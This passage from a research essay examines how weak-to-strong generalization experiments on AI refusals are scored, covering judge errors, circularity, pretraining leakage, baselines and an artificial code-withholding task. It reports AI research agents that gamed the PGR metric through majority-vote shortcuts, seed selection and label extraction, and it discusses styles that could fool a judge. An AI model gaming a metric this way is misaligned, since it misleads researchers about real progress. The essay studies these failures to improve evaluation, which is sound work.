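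A judge's errors also do more harm in training than in testing. A student trained on the judge's verdicts is rewarded for every bad reply the judge wrongly accepts, so it can learn to write more of them. A student trained only on the weak supervisor's replies gets no such reward. The same judge can therefore be too unreliable to train a student but accurate enough to test one, provided nobody uses its scores to choose among students.

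### Students stronger than every judge

These replies justify experiments that have a competent judge, but they don't show that a training method will work once no judge can check the student.

Cotra answers by extrapolating, and sees no particular reason why techniques that work in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, should stop working when models become slightly better than the best experts. This is reasonable for a small step, but existing results don't support extrapolating far. Burns and colleagues found that, with a fixed supervisor, PGR rose with student size on language datasets but fell on chess puzzles. Researchers would need to measure the trend for refusals separately, using supervisors and students of many sizes.

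Bowman and colleagues' participants also had trouble knowing when they had succeeded. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% of the time on QuALITY. Someone without the correct answers would have had little reason to doubt these votes.

The final check can be difficult even for experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software that non-experts request in ordinary language, and notes that reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise. *Testbed evals* describes a more extreme case, in which an AI system is told to develop only successors that it is confident are safe. People might read the system's plan and be unable to tell whether it was sound or only looked sound.

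When a very capable student gives partial help that is meant to be safe, such as a general overview of chemistry, it might include a detail that makes an attack easier, and there might be no judge available that would recognize the danger. The judge's q would then be lower for the student than for its supervisor, and PGR would be too high. Plain refusals don't raise this problem, however capable the model that wrote them, so an experiment with plain refusals can't show how often it would happen.

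### A ceiling model trained and scored by the same judge

Circularity is worse when the same judge helps train the ceiling model and then scores it. Researchers without trusted responses might sample several replies from the strong model for each training prompt, keep the ones the judge accepts, and fine-tune the ceiling model on them. The ceiling model will then learn the judge's mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

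Suppose a judge grades replies to 80 of 100 test prompts correctly and gets the other 20 backwards. On those 20, it accepts harmful replies that open with an apology and rejects safe ones that don't. The ceiling model gives acceptable replies to 76 of the 80 prompts but only 2 of the 20, because it learned from the judge. The next table compares two possible students. On those 20 prompts, student A mostly follows the policy and student B mostly follows the judge.

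| | Acceptable on the 80 | Acceptable on the 20 | True score | Judge's score | True PGR | PGR from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 56 | 10 | 66 | 66 | | |
| Student A | 68 | 14 | 82 | 74 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| Student B | 68 | 2 | 70 | 86 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Ceiling model | 76 | 2 | 78 | 94 | | |

Student A is better than the ceiling model, but the judge's scores make it look as if it recovered less than a third of the gap. Student B looks much better than student A because it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Regrading the replies with the same judge would give the same result.

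Researchers can defend this design by treating the judge's standard as the target. The judge's verdicts are then correct by definition, and PGR measures how much of that standard the student recovered from a weaker source. This is a legitimate experiment on how models generalize. Burns and colleagues' reward-modeling result is similar, since it measures agreement with recorded human choices whether or not those choices were wise. But researchers who take this view should report "recovered agreement with the judge", not recovered safety.

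Using a different judge separates scoring from the source of the trusted responses, but the two may then apply different policies. That mismatch may be why reward models usually scored Tao and Li's students above a ceiling model trained on people's choices. The scoring judge should therefore apply the same policy as the source of the trusted responses but make different mistakes.

### Refusals that the student already knew

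A student can also recover refusal behavior that its weak supervisor never taught it. Burns and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, which they call pretraining leakage. Their strong models were pretrained on text by people who could already do the tasks. For example, simple science questions like those in one of their test datasets very probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form. They say their results could be too optimistic, because a future system may have abilities that no human text demonstrates, and these could be harder to bring out.

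Refusals are common in the text that models learn from. The researchers behind *Base LLMs refuse too* gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, meaning models that have had pretraining but no separate training as chatbots. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. If a weak supervisor refused 30% and the chat version served as the ceiling, an average base model would have a PGR of 0.30 before any weak-to-strong training:

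(0.48 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.30

Some of these refusals probably come from chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data. Such transcripts can't easily explain why LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the requests, because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Many of its replies were "incompetent refusals", the researchers' term for replies to the effect that the model doesn't understand or doesn't know how to help. The researchers counted refusals by searching for common phrases, so these replies could be included. The 48% is therefore a rough measure of learned safety behavior.

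An experiment needs a baseline to separate what the student could already do from what it learned. The simplest is the strong pretrained model, given a suitable prompt but not trained on the weak supervisor's replies. In the running example, the supervisor, student and ceiling model have true rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, so PGR is 0.5. The next table shows how the interpretation of this PGR changes with the baseline.

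| Baseline's true rate | Student's gain over the baseline | Share of the gap from baseline to ceiling that the student closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +20 points | 0.67 |
| 0.68 | +2 points | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | −5 points | −1.00 |

In the last row, training on the weak supervisor's replies made the strong student worse, even though PGR shows that it recovered half the gap. The PGR is correct, but it compares the student with its supervisor, so it doesn't show whether the supervisor helped.

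The baseline's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* tested another base model, Pythia 12B, and reported that it refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, often incompetently. Researchers could make weak supervision look valuable by choosing a poor baseline prompt. To prevent this, they could tune that prompt as carefully as they tune the student's training. They would also need to test the baseline on harmless requests, since a model that refuses out of confusion will refuse those too.

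Such baselines exist for classification. Burns and colleagues prompted strong models with either no examples or five correctly labeled ones. For the largest models, five examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. Performance was worse when the five labels came from the weak supervisor, so the supervisor's mistakes still mattered. Wen and colleagues compared their agents' methods with several baselines, including an optimized prompt with no training. Most of the baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

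A prompted model may do badly just because it hasn't learned the format of a chat, so a low baseline doesn't prove that the weak supervisor taught the student which requests to refuse. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on responses alone, without the instructions, could still recognize and reject unsafe requests. A weak-to-strong study could adapt this method as a stricter control by training a copy of the strong model on the supervisor's replies with the prompts removed. If that copy refused the right requests as often as the student did, the supervisor would have taught the student how to phrase a refusal, but little about when to refuse.

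However, weak supervision is supposed to work by bringing out the student's prior knowledge, so that knowledge isn't simply contamination. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each student learned from a supervisor with about 1 billion parameters to pick the more harmless or more helpful of two stored replies. Students from the earliest checkpoints (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) did no better than their supervisor. Later ones outperformed it, and their scores eventually leveled off.

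Yao and colleagues also measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the correct choice from each stage's internal activity. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, this accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. A student with no relevant prior knowledge would therefore be a poor test of weak-to-strong training. The baseline should show whether the strong model already follows the policy, which is different from knowing enough to follow it.

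How much leakage matters also depends on what the experiment is meant to represent. Future models will presumably read many refusals during pretraining, so a student that has seen refusals of bomb-making requests is a realistic proxy for them. It is a less realistic proxy for a model that must refuse a request whose danger no person has recognized. Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that weak supervision can work without leakage. In their image-recognition experiment with AlexNet, the students outperformed their supervisor even though they had seen no category labels in pretraining.

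### What happened when PGR became a target

PGR becomes less informative when researchers, or AI agents working for them, search for the method with the highest score. Wen and colleagues' nine Claude agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 on a chat dataset, but they and similar agents also found ways to score well without solving the intended problem:

- On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor.
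- On coding problems, agents wrote tests and ran the code to find out whether it worked. They also grouped solutions by which model had written them, because some models were right more often.
- Agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best PGR and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents used the label-extraction trick described earlier on the test items they were least sure about.

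Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, despite substantial effort to make the datasets hard to exploit. A limit on submissions prevented the tricks only when it was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

The legitimate methods had mixed success on other tasks. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second best reached 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse. That method relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code. A method can get a high PGR mainly by using the student's existing knowledge, which is another reason to report a baseline without weak supervision.

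Some methods that took shortcuts by exploiting patterns in the data also did well on separate test sets, which had math problems from another source and harder coding problems. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying new methods on entirely separate datasets.

The agents were graded against stored labels, so they at least had to produce correct answers to raise their scores. With a judge, an agent could raise PGR without improving the student. In the running example, a style change that lowers q from 0.8 to 0.6 for only the student raises PGR from 0.50 to 0.93. An agent or a researcher who tried enough phrasings might find such a style by accident.

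A search also inflates PGR by chance. Suppose researchers compare 20 methods that all have a true PGR of 0.5, and the usual judge grades 500 separately sampled responses from each student. The best-looking method would have a measured PGR of about 0.78 on average, compared with about 0.69 if the responses were graded with true labels. Grading the winner again on new prompts would remove this bias, but a style that misleads the judge would also mislead it on the new prompts.

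### Other ways to test and report

Each of the following remedies addresses only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate judge for final scoring | Students or ceiling models that have learned one judge's mistakes | Mistakes that both judges make | Tao and Li regraded replies with other reward models and GPT-4 |
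| Raw scores beside PGR | Small gaps, and gains that come from a weak supervisor's low score | Errors in the scores | Burns and colleagues plot accuracy beside PGR; Ye and colleagues print all three scores |
| PGR from each of several judges | Conclusions that depend on the choice of judge | Mistakes that all the judges make | None of the six safety experiments compared earlier |
| A baseline without weak supervision | Refusals the student already knew | Errors in the scores | Wen and colleagues, and Burns and colleagues, for classification |
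| An artificial refusal policy | Judge errors and pretraining leakage | Whether the result applies to real refusals | None of the six safety experiments compared earlier |

A separate judge is most useful if nobody consults it until the end. In Lyu and colleagues' study, a reward model had already selected which versions GPT-4 and the human raters would grade. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's follow-up to the agent experiment came closer to this standard. The agents improved scores on public safety benchmarks, and the researchers then tested the best method with Petri, an automated audit that holds longer conversations with a model. The model remained safer under the audit. This is better evidence than a benchmark score alone, but Petri is also automated and makes errors of its own. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's summary of the follow-up, calls measuring the success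 of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Reporting PGR from several judges would make some weak results obvious. In the earlier illustration with Kim and Kim's data, PGR for Mistral-7B was −0.09 with one judge and 0.24 with the other, so even its sign was uncertain. A narrow range would be less informative, because it isn't a confidence interval and judges that make the same mistakes can agree closely on a wrong value.

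An artificial refusal policy removes the need for a judge. Suppose each prompt contains an invented six-digit code for an animal's file and asks the model to repeat it. The policy is to withhold the code if the animal lays eggs and to give it otherwise. A program can grade any reply by searching for the code, however the model words its refusal. Giving out a chicken's code counts as harmful compliance, and withholding an otter's counts as over-refusal.

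The weak supervisor might misclassify the platypus as an animal that doesn't lay eggs and give out its code in the training data. A student that classified animals more accurately could learn the rule from the other examples and withhold the code anyway. Pretraining is unlikely to have taught a model to withhold egg-layers' codes, so the baseline should do badly. The ceiling model would learn from replies that are correct by construction, and all three models would be scored exactly on both kinds of prompts.

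The rule should depend on something the strong model understands better than the weak one but has never used as a reason to refuse. If researchers picked the forbidden animals at random, the strong model would know nothing that could help it correct the weak model's mistakes, and a low PGR would be little evidence about real refusals.

*Artificial Sandwiching* (Bowman, 2022) proposes replacing the non-expert person in a sandwiching experiment with a model. Commenters suggested similar ways to build in a known answer. One was to give the small model a clear goal in a hidden prompt, then check whether the large model pursues it. Another was to have a weak chess program learn from a strong one that recommends bad moves at a rate the researchers control. Bowman doubted that learning from such a noisy adviser would capture a problem specific to alignment.

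The same doubt applies to the artificial task of withholding secret codes for egg-laying animals. Withholding a number is much simpler than deciding how much general information about explosives is safe, and a model has no prior habit of giving or refusing such codes. A high PGR on this task would show that a student can learn when to refuse from a supervisor that sometimes gets it wrong. Researchers could test whether this extends to dangerous requests by training the same pairs of models on both tasks and checking whether the methods that do best on the artificial task also do best on real refusals, as scored by a separate judge with a sample of human labels.
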